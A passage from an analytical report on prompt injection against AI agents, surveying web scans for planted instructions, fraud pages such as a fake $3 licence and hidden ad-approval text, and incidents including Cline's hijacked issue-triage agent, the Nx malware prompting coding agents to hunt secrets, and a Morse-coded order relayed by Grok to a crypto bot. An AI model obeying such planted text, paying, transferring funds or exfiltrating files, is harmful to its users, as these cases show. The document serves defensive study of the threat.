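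The remaining objection is that AI poses graver dangers than, say, a stolen card number. Some people fear that a user could one day persuade a powerful model to ignore its safety rules and help build a weapon that endangers millions. Li and colleagues answer that attacks on agents are already realistic and could badly damage security and privacy as companies build agents into more software. They add that working on one problem doesn't prevent work on the other and may help it.

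They are right that a worse danger elsewhere is no reason to tolerate theft. But security teams have limited money and time, so the two problems compete, at least for attention. The three objections also leave out the most important practical doubt, whether criminals would bother to carry out these attacks.

### Why a criminal might not bother

Google argued in April 2026 that for some years this technique wasn't worthwhile for attackers. They regarded it as exotic and difficult, and even when an attacker took control of an AI system, the system often couldn't carry out the malicious action reliably. A fraudster who already made a living by sending people fake delivery notices would have had little reason to learn the technique.

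Incident records seem to support this. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026), a post by a security consultancy, compares two rankings. Prompt injection has been first for three years on the list of language model risks that OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, compiles with experts, but it is twelfth in the public record of incidents. The rankings measure different things, since experts can rank what might happen, while an incident enters the record only after someone notices it and makes it public. Another possible reason for the gap follows from Thacker's argument. If investigators name the fault that let the data out, a breach that began with injected text may be recorded as a permissions failure.

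Researchers have had a similar dispute before, over adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, so that a machine learning system misreads them. In the best-known case, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could keep a self-driving car from recognising it. Schulhoff knows of hardly any real attacks of this kind, and someone who wanted to cause a crash could take the sign down instead.

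Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that papers on defences mostly studied toy games unrelated to any specific security concern. They also found that these papers did not define precisely what a real attacker could and couldn't do. The complaint carried weight because most of the group worked at Google Brain, a leading machine learning laboratory.

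Four years later, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, called for descriptions of attackers that include the cost of an attack. Gradients show how each small change to an input would shift a model's answer, and an attacker normally needs access to the model's internals to compute them. Apruzzese said the paper grew out of a seminar where practitioners did not see most of this research as describing a problem they had. One summary of their experience was "Real attackers guess". The team also published 100 "evasive" phishing pages and an analysis of a 2021 contest on phishing detection.

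*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, repeats their observation that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. It describes simple, blind changes as the most practical attack, because they require neither knowledge of the model nor the ability to query it.

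The precedent is a good reason not to treat a laboratory success as a forecast of crime. A useful test has to specify the attacker's goal, access and budget. Some experiments on agents don't meet this standard, including the phishing test in which Li and colleagues assumed that the user's email password was already in the agent's instructions.

But the main reason for dismissing adversarial examples doesn't apply to injected text. Li and colleagues agree that gradient methods are impractical against agents because they require either the model's internals or a very large number of queries, but their own handwritten text needed neither. If real attackers prefer guessing and simple tricks, a persuasive paragraph on a web page is the sort of thing they would try. They also have more to gain from attacking a shopping agent, which may hold a card number, than from making a car miss a stop sign,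 which earns them nothing. Apruzzese and colleagues didn't find that criminals leave machine learning systems alone, either. Phishers had a strong motive to get past automated detectors, and the dispute was about which methods they used.

### A danger still ahead

Google doesn't expect its cost-and-benefit argument to remain true. More capable AI systems are more valuable targets, which raises v in the rough calculation from the first section. Attackers have also begun to automate their work with agents, which makes attacks cheaper and lowers c. The company therefore expected attempts to grow in number and sophistication "in the near future", and its scans had already found more malicious text in February 2026 than in November 2025.

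OpenAI similarly wrote on 7 November 2025 that it had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers" but expected them to spend significant time and resources on it. OpenAI monitors its own products for attacks, so it was well placed to know about attacks on ChatGPT, but much less so about attacks on other companies' agents. It didn't say how much adoption would count as significant. The statement is eleven months old, and Underhill has since reported criminals developing tools for these attacks.

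Several people say there have been few damaging attacks because agents are still at an early stage. Apostol Vassilev, an expert on attacks against AI at NIST, told the security vendor Tanium that there was no avalanche of exploits because agents "aren't deployed in primetime yet". In his essay, Schulhoff partly attributes the lack of really damaging cases to companies not having deployed agents very widely and to the agents not being very good. He went further on Lenny's Podcast. The host read out a statement by Alex Komoroske, who also writes about these risks, that early adoption was the only reason there had been no massive attack, and Schulhoff said he completely agreed. The summary on the episode's official page, *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, gives a different sole reason, that agents weren't yet capable of real damage.

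Schulhoff's written version is the most believable because it allows both adoption and capability as reasons. It also fits Google's remark that hijacked systems used to bungle the attacker's task. Komoroske's stronger claim, that only a shortage of agents held criminals back, has the advantage of being testable. If it is right, harm should have risen since late 2025 along with the number of agents. Arslan reports that 82% of enterprises now deploy agents, but that figure doesn't show how many of those agents can reach a mailbox or a bank account. A small rise in harm would therefore weaken the claim without refuting it.

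Some attackers may be waiting. Miessler, in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, imagines a criminal group or a government that has spent months listing email addresses, web forms and Telegram accounts that agents might read. It holds back until enough people have connected agents to them, then releases a worm, an attack that spreads by itself from one victim to the next. He thinks this becomes more likely in late 2026 or early 2027, if freely available models catch up with the best commercial models of 2026.

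Waiting is risky for an attacker, because the maker may fix the weakness or a rival may use it first. A spy agency might accept that risk, but a thief who can steal something today probably won't. The idea that attackers are waiting is also hard to test, since a year would be just as quiet if they had lost interest.

### What an absence of attacks can prove

Simon Willison has worried about how a long quiet period affects the people who build agents. In December 2025, he asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm (Willison, 2025). He was recommending Johann Rehberger's essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, whose title uses a phrase Diane Vaughan coined for how organisations drift into danger. An organisation ignores a safety rule and nothing bad happens, so it keeps ignoring the rule until doing so becomes part of its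 culture. Some accounts of the Challenger space shuttle disaster partly blame this habit.

Rehberger sees the same drift among companies that sell and use AI. They let a model's output trigger actions with real consequences, although the model doesn't follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved. Because this usually goes well, they become less careful or stop having a person check, and come to treat the lack of a successful attack as proof of robust security.

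Simple arithmetic supports him on that last point. Let N and s stand, as before, for the agents reached and the share that obeys, and let d be the chance that a victim notices and the case becomes public. The expected number of known cases is then

N × s × d.

As an invented example, if hostile text reached 1,000 agents, 5% obeyed it and 2% of the successful attacks became public, attackers would hijack 50 agents and the public would hear of one case on average. The chance of the public hearing of none would be better than one in three (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). There would also be no public cases if no hostile text had reached the agents, and in that case the lack of cases would not be evidence of how well they resist attacks. A company can learn how well its agents resist only by attacking them itself or by counting the real attempts that failed.

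Rehberger shows that a quiet period doesn't prove agents safe, but not that they are in danger. The argument also weakens as hostile text reaches more agents. If it reached a million and the other two figures stayed the same, about a thousand cases would become public. If none did, widespread hidden theft would be plausible only if victims almost never noticed, and a stolen payment usually shows up on somebody's bank statement. A continued lack of known losses would therefore be fairly good evidence against large-scale theft of money. It would be weaker evidence about copied documents, because the owner still has the originals and may never find out.

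Google searched monthly archives of two to three billion web pages and found little use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Because Google searched the open web directly, the result is real evidence that few criminals were planting these attacks there at the time. But the archives contain no private email, so the search would have missed attacks like EchoLeak, which needed only one email.

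## Attack instructions found on the open web

At least five research teams, including Google's, searched real websites for planted instructions and published their results in 2026. All five found some. The instructions range from jokes to attempted payment fraud, but most in the largest collection are not attacks on people who use agents.

### Eight pages in a million

Khodayari and colleagues made the most complete count of these instructions. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, because having a machine learning model read every page would have taken too much computing power. They collected the phrases from published examples and added variations by swapping in similar words. Two reviewers then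 checked the matches, labelling near-identical ones as a group and reading the doubtful ones individually.

Of the archive's 27,860 phrase matches, 12,075 were confirmed as attack instructions. Tutorials, code samples and news articles also contain matching phrases because they quote them to explain the attack. The confirmed instances were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million, from only 285 hosts.

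At that rate, an agent that opened 100 random pages a day would encounter planted text a little less than once every three years, while a million such agents would encounter it about 800 times a day. These figures are rough because no agent browses at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites and a concentration among those ranked between 100,000 and a million, so an agent that keeps to well-known sites should encounter less of it. An attacker can offset this by getting a page to the top of the search results for a well-chosen query.

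The larger total in the paper, 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts, includes results from Censys and Shodan, which scan internet addresses directly and so reach servers that no web page links to. The researchers searched these services only for pages that matched the phrases, so the results add examples but don't help to estimate how common planted text is.

The collection is also repetitive. Texts built from 54 templates, with only details changed, account for 95% of it. The most common template tells the model to return random numbers. Another, which tells it to repeat a fixed text endlessly, appeared on 1,018 hosts. Almost as many hosts, 1,017, used one particular HTTP header, a line of technical information sent with a page that browsers don't display. These are probably the same hosts, and if so, half of the hosts in the collection carry the same copied line.

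### Website owners against bots

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instances by apparent purpose. Some have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing bots, for example by making them include a telltale word | 3,096 | 245 |
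| Replacing the system's task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

The researchers class disruption as offensive and the protection of material as defensive, but these two largest groups overlap heavily. At least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must belong to both (1,864 + 1,795 − 2,042). On most of these sites, the nonsense looks like a way to spoil the data for companies that copy pages without permission. Site operators themselves wrote 78% of all instances. An operator who fills a bot's database with random numbers is causing trouble for the bot's owner, but isn't trying to take over a user's mailbox.

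Openly dangerous instructions are rare, making up about 1% of the collection. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine targeted the system's own standing instructions and only four targeted other secrets. Another 157 instances, listed under disruption in the table, contained destructive commands, such as ones to delete files or database tables.

Promotion is more common and has an obvious commercial motive. Some pages contain instructions for AI search tools to cite them as the authority on a subject, or to write only praise. Instructions like the hidden CV line that David C described also appear on real pages, with 48 instances on 23 hosts recommending a job candidate. Google also found promotional instructions that seemed to come from automated marketing software. If anyone is making money from planted text on public pages, it is more likely to be advertisers than thieves. Users of these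 AI tools may get a biased recommendation, which is a real harm but a much smaller one than a stolen card number.

Li and colleagues had warned that attackers could fill popular forums with hostile posts. In the archive, Khodayari and colleagues found only 220 instances in comments and other user posts, on 127 pages. So nobody seems to have been doing this on a large scale in October 2025, at least not with familiar phrases on forums the archive covers.

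Most of the text is not new either. The researchers looked up older copies of the pages in the Internet Archive, and 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained planted instructions. This figure indicates the age of the instructions now online but doesn't measure how long such text usually lasts. When the researchers reloaded pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in ordinary page content were gone, in some cases because a job advert had closed or a form had changed.

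### A rise of 32%, but from what?

Google used the same archive for its April 2026 report. Its researchers searched for common injection phrases, then had Gemini, the company's language model, judge the purpose of each suspicious text and whether it fit the document's subject. Finally, people reviewed the results.

Most of the instructions found were harmless or self-interested. Some site owners hid pranks that changed an assistant's tone, and others asked AI tools to add useful context to their summaries. Some posted promotional text or notices telling agents to stay away. One owner went further and tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading.

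Google's malicious category consisted of attempts to steal data and instructions for assistants to delete all the files on a user's computer. The theft attempts were few and unsophisticated, and the example Google published was a website author's experiment. Google thought the deletion instructions were unlikely to succeed. It concluded that attackers had not yet put published research to use at scale, and the 13 theft attempts that Khodayari and colleagues found are consistent with that. But the two teams searched the same archive for similar phrases, so they would have missed many of the same attacks.

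The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the number of pages. A rise from 25 pages to 33 could easily be chance, while a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 would be much harder to dismiss. Even then, one owner copying a text across hundreds of pages could cause much of the increase. Two readings three months apart can't establish a trend, though growth at that rate would triple the number in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0).

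The archive leaves out most social media, because sites such as LinkedIn, Facebook and X require a login or block crawlers. People have found planted instructions on social media too, but Google left those for a separate study.

### Fraudsters among the pranksters

Security companies have mostly published examples rather than counts. In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, published *Fooling AI Agents*, which describes 13 cases from data the company gathers while protecting its customers. Across everything the company detected, the most common aims were to make an AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), to destroy data (14.2%) and to get an AI moderator to approve content (9.5%). The report gives no totals for these percentages. Six, three and two cases out of 21 would give almost exactly the same figures, but so could a much larger sample.

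In one of these cases, clearly the work of a fraudster, a scam page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve the page. The fraudster hid and reworded the instructions in many ways, so that one might get through where others failed. If the AI reviewer were deceived, shoppers would lose money. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported case of its kind, and knows of no confirmed case of such a trick working on an ad checker in actual use.

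Other pages in the collection targeted agents that can make payments, with instructions to buy running shoes, take out a subscription, make a donation or send $5,000 through PayPal. The ad page shows that at least one criminal thought planting text was worth some effort, but the motives behind the payment pages are less clear.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani's April study for Forcepoint, covers the same $5,000 instruction. Sewani started from four common trigger phrases and selected ten live examples. At least one site appears in both collections, so adding their totals would count it twice. Sewani takes the exact sum and the step-by-step directions as signs that the attack was ready to use. But the PayPal account has the same name as one of the two websites carrying the instruction, and most people would soon notice that $5,000 was missing. Whoever wrote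 the instruction may be a careless thief or may be joking.

Several of his other examples are just as ambiguous. He classifies one as an attempt to steal an API key, a password that programs use. The text also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", which is what hacking competitions call the hidden answer, so a puzzle-setter may have written it to stop contestants from cheating. Another example is a site owner's request for a poem about corn. A third carries the label "AI funnies", which Sewani reads as camouflage but which could be accurate.

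Sewani argues that finding the same templates on several sites points to organised tools rather than isolated experiments. Khodayari and colleagues found far more reuse but no evidence of coordination, and website owners copying a line from each other would produce the same pattern. Khodayari's team also found 1,262 copies of an instruction to send users to another site, a design also among Sewani's ten, all on a single host. According to Help Net Security, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

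Sewani writes that every case ends with a real-world action, but he reports no tests or victims. Forcepoint has since called the ten examples "working attacks", but his findings don't show that they work.

### What happened when models read the text

Khodayari and colleagues did test the instructions they found. They drew 100 different instructions at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and the researchers read every answer. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%. Three small models accounted for 50 of these, while two closed-source commercial models followed it in five of their 800 trials. In six trials, a model recognised the injection and still followed it.

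When the researchers stripped pages down to plain text, models obeyed the instructions 3.9% of the time overall, and small models 8%. In formats that kept more of the page's structure, the overall rates were between 0.2% and 1.1%. This is probably because models can use the structure to tell which text is hidden, while in plain text a concealed instruction looks like any other sentence.

The low rates partly reflect input errors rather than resistance to the attacks. About a quarter of the trials with the longest format, and a fifth of those with the page's full code, ended in an error because the input was too long for some models. Plain text has a different problem as a test. Stripping a page normally removes its headers and hidden comments, so any instruction placed there would not have reached the model.

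Even a perfect version of this experiment would be weak evidence about agents with tools, because a model that only summarises can't send money. Much of the planted text also asks for nonsense or praise, and a model that complies produces a bad summary but doesn't harm anyone's accounts. An agent partway through a longer task has to choose its next step, so a page that suggests one may influence it more than it would a summariser. But commercial agents often have protections that a bare model lacks, such as asking the user before a purchase. Khodayari and colleagues accept that other tasks could produce higher or lower rates.

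Zscaler's July test came closer to a real agent. It was based on two campaigns that Mascellino had already reported on, one of which used a fake documentation page for a Python code library. The attacker wrote on the page, and repeated in its metadata and hidden text, that agents needed a $3 licence to fix an error. The attacker had also filled the page with keywords so that it would rank highly in searches for the library. The page offered payment by card or cryptocurrency, and human visitors saw the same offer.

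Zscaler found that at least one text planted on the public web can make an AI agent spend money. It built an agent that could browse and pay, and ran it with 26 models in a sealed test environment with no real money. The agent made the payment when running on four of them: two of Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

The agent in that test had no spending limit and was told to decide for itself which tools to use. A product that pauses before every purchase would have let its user refuse, though a developer who wanted the error fixed might well have approved $3. The figure of four out of 26 is a share of models, not of attempts, so it doesn't mean that 15% of attacks succeed.

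It probably helped that the licence page presented the payment as part of the agent's task, since most of the instructions in the larger collection are open attempts to replace the task. A programmer's agent that hits an error is supposed to look for a fix, and some fixes cost money.

The other campaign used a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text instructing AI systems to rank the fake site first. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they also had the official site to compare it with. Without that comparison, GPT-5.4 accepted it in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. No money moved because of these errors, but a person who trusted such an answer might log in to the fake site.

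Zscaler describes its results as "measurable real-world impact", though it measured them in its own test environment. The cryptocurrency wallet on the licence page had received real payments, but they were larger than the amount the page asked for. Zscaler suggests the attacker had used the wallet in earlier scams. A human developer could also have paid, and there is no evidence that any of the money came from an agent.

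The operation behind the licence page looks persistent. Zscaler linked it to ten repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, each leading to a similar website. The pretexts include restaurant bookings, visa applications and image licences, and one of the ten sites is the running-shoe page that Unit 42 had already listed in March. Someone who sets up ten different traps and keeps at least one online for months is probably not playing a prank. They may be looking for a version that makes money, although a researcher measuring how easily agents can be tricked into paying might build much the same thing.

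### Tools for sale

Criminals may soon no longer need to write such text themselves. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reported on 30 July that the security company Proofpoint had found tools and services for indirect prompt injection on closed criminal forums. Their makers were developing, refining and advertising them, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Underhill's August report describes the same development and may draw on the same research, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

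An advertisement shows that a seller expects customers, but not that anyone has bought the tool or that it works. Buyers in this market have good reason for doubt. According to the security company Rapid7, sellers exploit the name of WormGPT, a criminal chatbot whose creator shut it down in August 2023, and there is little independent verification of what many such tools can do.

Another security company, Sophos, found forum users asking each other for help with AI tools, from basic set-up to practical methods. This suggests that many would-be attackers currently lack the skills to build an injection attack and adapt it when it fails, and so might buy a ready-made tool. If these tools work, lack of skill will stop fewer people than it did when Google and Khodayari and colleagues took their measurements, the latest in February.

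### Where a web scan cannot look

A scan of the public web misses private email, shared documents, private code repositories and pages behind a login, where agents also read text written by strangers. An attacker who wants one company's data has little reason to put attack instructions on a public page where security researchers can find them.

A scan can miss hostile text even on a public page. A website can recognise an AI agent and send the text only to it, while the archive's crawler receives a harmless version. The search by Khodayari and colleagues also couldn't detect instructions inside images and may have missed ones in other languages or disguised wording, so they describe their count as a lower bound.

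The most serious gap is probably attacks with unfamiliar wording. The researchers report that 99% of their instances try directly to replace the model's task, but they had searched largely for phrases that do this. A post that simply tells an agent to continue on another site, as in the refrigerator attack, might contain none of the 3,963 phrases. The plausible stories that, according to OpenAI, are replacing blunt orders might not contain any either. Searches of this kind therefore most easily find the crudest attacks, which current models are also most likely to resist.

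The scans still give sceptics evidence that, up to February 2026, few people were planting recognisable data-theft instructions on public English-language websites, and that those who did showed little skill. The scans would probably have detected a large criminal campaign that used the well-known phrases. They don't provide the same evidence about email, or about the months since criminals began advertising tools.

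People who think the danger is already serious can point to the scam advertisement and the licence page as evidence that some attackers have moved beyond jokes. The four models that paid are evidence that such a page can work. But the 15,387 instances can't be counted as attacks on users, because so many are website owners' defences against bots. None of the five teams identified a person or company that lost something because an agent obeyed planted text.

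Companies that run agents could measure exposure much better, because they can record what their agents read in mailboxes as well as on websites. Google is one of those companies, but it scanned a public archive instead, partly so that other researchers could repeat the work.

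## Attacks with confirmed victims

Most of what is known about victims of attacks involving agents comes from reports that companies publish after break-ins to their products. Apart from the remote-work bot of 2022, five cases between July 2025 and May 2026 are documented well enough to examine. Three involved tools for programmers and two involved cryptocurrency. Agents did much of the damage in some cases and almost none in others, so in each case it matters whether the attacker could have done the same without an agent.

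### An issue title and Cline's releases

Cline is an AI coding assistant that programmers use in an editor or from the command line. On 17 February 2026, a stranger published an altered version of the command-line program under Cline's name. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's own account, traces the problem to an agent that Cline set up the previous December to sort its "issues", the bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can file. The agent used Anthropic's Claude to read each new issue and could run commands on the machine it ran on, so an outsider could write an issue title that got Claude to run commands the outsider had chosen.

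That machine alone would have been of little use to an intruder, because the agent's job had no permission to change Cline's code. But that job and the one that built Cline's nightly test releases shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time. An intruder could tamper with the cache to take over the nightly job and steal the tokens (passwords that programs use) that Cline used to publish its software. The tokens for nightly releases also worked for the main ones, as Khan explained in *Clinejection* (2026), so an attacker could have sent malicious software to millions of developers.

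Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness, reported it privately on 1 January. Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. The company then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, one of which gave access to npm, the public library from which programmers install JavaScript software. Staff deleted the wrong npm token, but the page they used to check their work showed no active tokens. The exposed token still worked, and someone used it eight days later.

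The altered release stayed up for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw*. The only change from the previous version was that it also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, without asking. Rizwan reports that nobody took user data, and that Cline checked every release since December and found no other unauthorised one. The confirmed harm is therefore an unwanted program on some people's computers. The intruder could have used the same token to send them a program that stole their passwords.

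The evidence that the token theft began with a prompt injection is strong but indirect. Rizwan presents the prompt injection weakness as the cause and credits Khan with spotting signs of an intrusion in the nightly release jobs, but he does not quote a hostile title or say when the intruder took the token.

The attack also depended on familiar failures. A low-security job shared a cache with a high-security one, a warning went unanswered for more than five weeks, and nobody properly cancelled a token. Cancelling the right token would have prevented the February release, which supports Thacker's view that injected text is usually only a delivery mechanism. But the attacker got in through the agent. Filing an issue doesn't normally run anything, and Rizwan compares Cline's set-up to giving every GitHub user access to the machine's command line.

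### Nx and its thieves' assistants

Six months earlier, attackers had compromised releases of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software, by a similar route that involved no AI agent. Strumpflohner (2025), writing for the Nx team in *S1ngularity*, explains that an automated job checked the titles of code changes proposed by outsiders. It passed each title to the command line without cleaning it, so the computer ran any commands an attacker put there. The job also had permission to change the repository because of an old default setting. The attackers used that permission to steal Nx's npm token and published malicious versions of Nx on 26 August 2025.

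Programmers know how to fix a flaw like the one at Nx, just as they know how to fix SQL injection. But Cline had no equivalent fix for its agent, so the company removed the agent and decided that any similar automation in the future would be read-only, with no command-line access.

The malicious Nx versions were available for four hours, and people install Nx about 6 million times a week. On each computer that installed one of these versions, a script collected tokens and other secrets. It also looked for three AI coding agents (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) and prompted any it found to search the disk for files worth stealing. It then uploaded the results to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts. Because the script was already running on the computer, it could prompt the agents as if it were the owner, so the attackers didn't have to hide instructions in a web page.

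More than 1,700 users had secrets leaked in this way, according to *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts, about two-thirds of which belonged to organisations.

The agents added little to the theft. About half of the victims had no agent installed. Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests it received, and Gemini's default limits on which folders it can open blocked almost a quarter of its searches. In many other cases an agent searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The agents' searches produced stolen data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets among the 20,000 files taken this way. The attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000, so the agents accounted for at most about one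 in twenty.

These numbers are rare evidence of how agents behave in a real attack. Safety training made some difference, but Claude didn't refuse most of the requests, perhaps because a programmer might reasonably ask an agent to find configuration files. The attackers changed their wording at least twice during the attack. In one version they claimed to be doing authorised security testing, and Wiz found that this wording prompted refusals.

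The worst known consequence came later, at a company whose GitHub token the malware had stolen. Google Cloud attributes the break-in to a group it calls UNC6426, which gained full administrator rights over the company's Amazon cloud systems in less than 72 hours. The intruders copied data and did damage, according to Help Net Security's *Software vulnerabilities push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions*. The malware had also used an AI tool on the infected computer to look for interesting files, but Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* calls the AI-assisted part of the attack "attempted". The intruders got in with the token, which the malware could collect without an agent, and overly broad permissions let them go further.

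### Grok, Bankr and a message in Morse code

In contrast, a theft in early May 2026 depended on agents from beginning to end. Bankr is a service that lets customers buy, sell and send cryptocurrency by writing ordinary sentences to a bot, Bankrbot, on the social network X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers people publicly on X.

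The thief got Grok to decode a Morse code message. Grok's public reply contained the decoded text, an order for Bankrbot to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens. Bankrbot treated the reply as an instruction from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens, worth about $200,000, to the thief. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reports that a developer known as 0xDeployer said 80% of the money had come back. The thief may be allowed to keep the rest as an informal reward for finding the flaw.

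Translating Morse code is a harmless request, and Bankrbot is designed to carry out an owner's orders. Connecting the two bots created the vulnerability, because anyone could influence Grok's public posts and Bankr treated those posts as permission to spend money. In the terms used earlier, Grok's reply was the source and Bankrbot's power to transfer tokens was the sink.

An earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored Grok's replies to guard against this danger, but the developers did not carry the block over to the new version. The wallet also held a membership token that gave it wider rights to transfer money. The Insider reports that the token was already there, while Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* reports that the thief sent it to the wallet. If the second account is right, an outsider could increase the agent's powers just by sending it a token.

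Without a language model, the thief would have needed to break into Grok's account to post the order. This makes the theft the clearest case of money stolen through prompt injection. But the wallet belonged to a chatbot's account, so the case doesn't show that a thief could have emptied an ordinary customer's wallet the same way.

Bankr's customers did lose money two weeks later. On 19 May the company announced that an attacker had got into 14 wallets and promised to refund every loss. Some customers reported losing as much as $150,000 from one wallet. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, thought the attacker had again exploited the link between Grok and Bankrbot, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026). The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) gives much the same explanation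 and adds that the attacker used encoded messages such as Morse code.

There are several reasons to doubt this explanation. Austen Allred, an entrepreneur who lost Ether in the attack, saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account. Bitcoinist takes this to suggest that the attacker had obtained the private keys, the secret codes that control a wallet. Bankr told victims to create new wallets on a clean device and to check their computers for malicious software, which is sensible advice after any theft but especially after a theft of keys. Bankr had also said after the first theft that its bot would no longer act on Grok's replies, so a repeat of that attack would mean that the new block had failed within weeks.

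Yu's evidence was also weak. He took the explanation from a reply by @bankrbot, an account that Bankr uses for announcements but that its AI bot also runs on, so a language model may have written the reply.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. The Merkle estimates at least $170,000. Yu identified three addresses linked to the attacker that held $440,000 in total, but some of that money could have come from elsewhere. The theft is confirmed, but there is no confirmation that the attacker carried it out through an agent.

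### A near miss at Amazon

The Amazon Q case of July 2025 could have been far more destructive than any of these. An intruder added malicious code to the extension that connects Amazon Q, a coding agent, to the code editor VS Code. The code ran the agent with a prompt to wipe the computer it was running on and delete the user's cloud resources, according to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025). People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), though many of them would not have had the altered version.

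Amazon shipped an intruder's malicious code in an official release of its Q Developer coding extension, but a syntax error stopped the code from running. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), published by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, states that the code changed nothing in any customer's systems. AWS blames an access token with more permissions than it needed, which let the intruder commit code to the repository. Amazon is the only confirmed victim, since it had to withdraw the release and replace its credentials.

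An intruder who can add code to an extension could have that code delete files directly. Using an agent instead is less reliable, since the agent may refuse or misunderstand. In its analysis of Nx, Wiz suggests that attackers may do so anyway because a request in ordinary language is flexible and unfamiliar, so it may get past security software that looks for known kinds of malicious code.

The five cases compare as follows.

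| Case | Way in | What the agent did | Ordinary fault | Known effect | Possible without an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Access token with too many powers | Nothing, because the code failed | Excessive permissions | Amazon withdrew a release; no known harm to customers | Yes |
| Nx, August 2025 | Commands in the title of a code change | Searched victims' disks for files | Uncleaned title, excessive permissions | Over 1,700 users' secrets leaked; at least 480 accounts had private code exposed | Yes, with almost all of the damage |
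| Cline, February 2026 | Probably instructions in an issue title | Probably ran the intruder's commands | Shared cache, unanswered warning, live token | About 4,000 downloads; no user data taken | Not by this route |
| Grok and Bankr, early May 2026 | Coded message to Grok | Repeated the order and carried it out | Missing block on Grok's replies | About $200,000 taken, 80% returned | No |
| Bankr customers, 19 May 2026 | Injection or stolen keys | Unknown | Unknown | 14 wallets, $170,000 to $440,000, refund promised | Yes, if someone stole the keys |

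In both 2025 cases, the attackers broke in by ordinary means and then tried to use agents as tools. In the two later cases, Cline and the first Bankr theft, the attackers got in through the agent. Four cases are too few to establish a trend, but attacks through the agent matter more to this dispute because they give an outsider access he would not otherwise have. They have done much less harm so far, however. The Nx attack had by far the most victims, and almost all of them would have lost their secrets even if AI agents had never existed.

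Malicious add-ons could also let attackers take over an agent. The Insider reports that researchers found a flaw in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that would have let attackers upload harmful "skills" and take control of agents. The flaw doesn't belong in the table because it is a disclosed vulnerability rather than a confirmed compromise.

### The 21 multi-stage attacks

A much larger count comes from Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, whose co-authors include the well-known security writer Bruce Schneier. They argue that prompt injection has developed into a kind of malicious software, which they call promptware, and they divide an attack into seven stages:

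1. getting hostile text into the model's context
2. overcoming the model's refusals
3. finding out what the system can reach
4. surviving in its memory or stored documents
5. receiving new orders from the attacker
6. spreading to other agents, users or programs
7. doing the intended harm.

A review of 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 reports that at least 21 attacks passed through four or more of these stages.

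The paper's attack counts don't quite agree. The abstract gives 21, the introduction gives at least 15, and the table of stages lists 13 attacks with four stages and nine with five, 22 in total. The figure of 15 seems to cover only 2025 and 2026. The kind of event counted matters much more than the difference between 21 and 22.

Most of the 36 are demonstrations or flaws that researchers reported to the maker. These include EchoLeak, Morris II (a worm from March 2024 that copied itself from one AI email assistant to the next), and an attack in which researchers used a calendar invitation to make Google's assistant operate devices in a smart home. The main table has a column for every stage of an attack but no column for victims.

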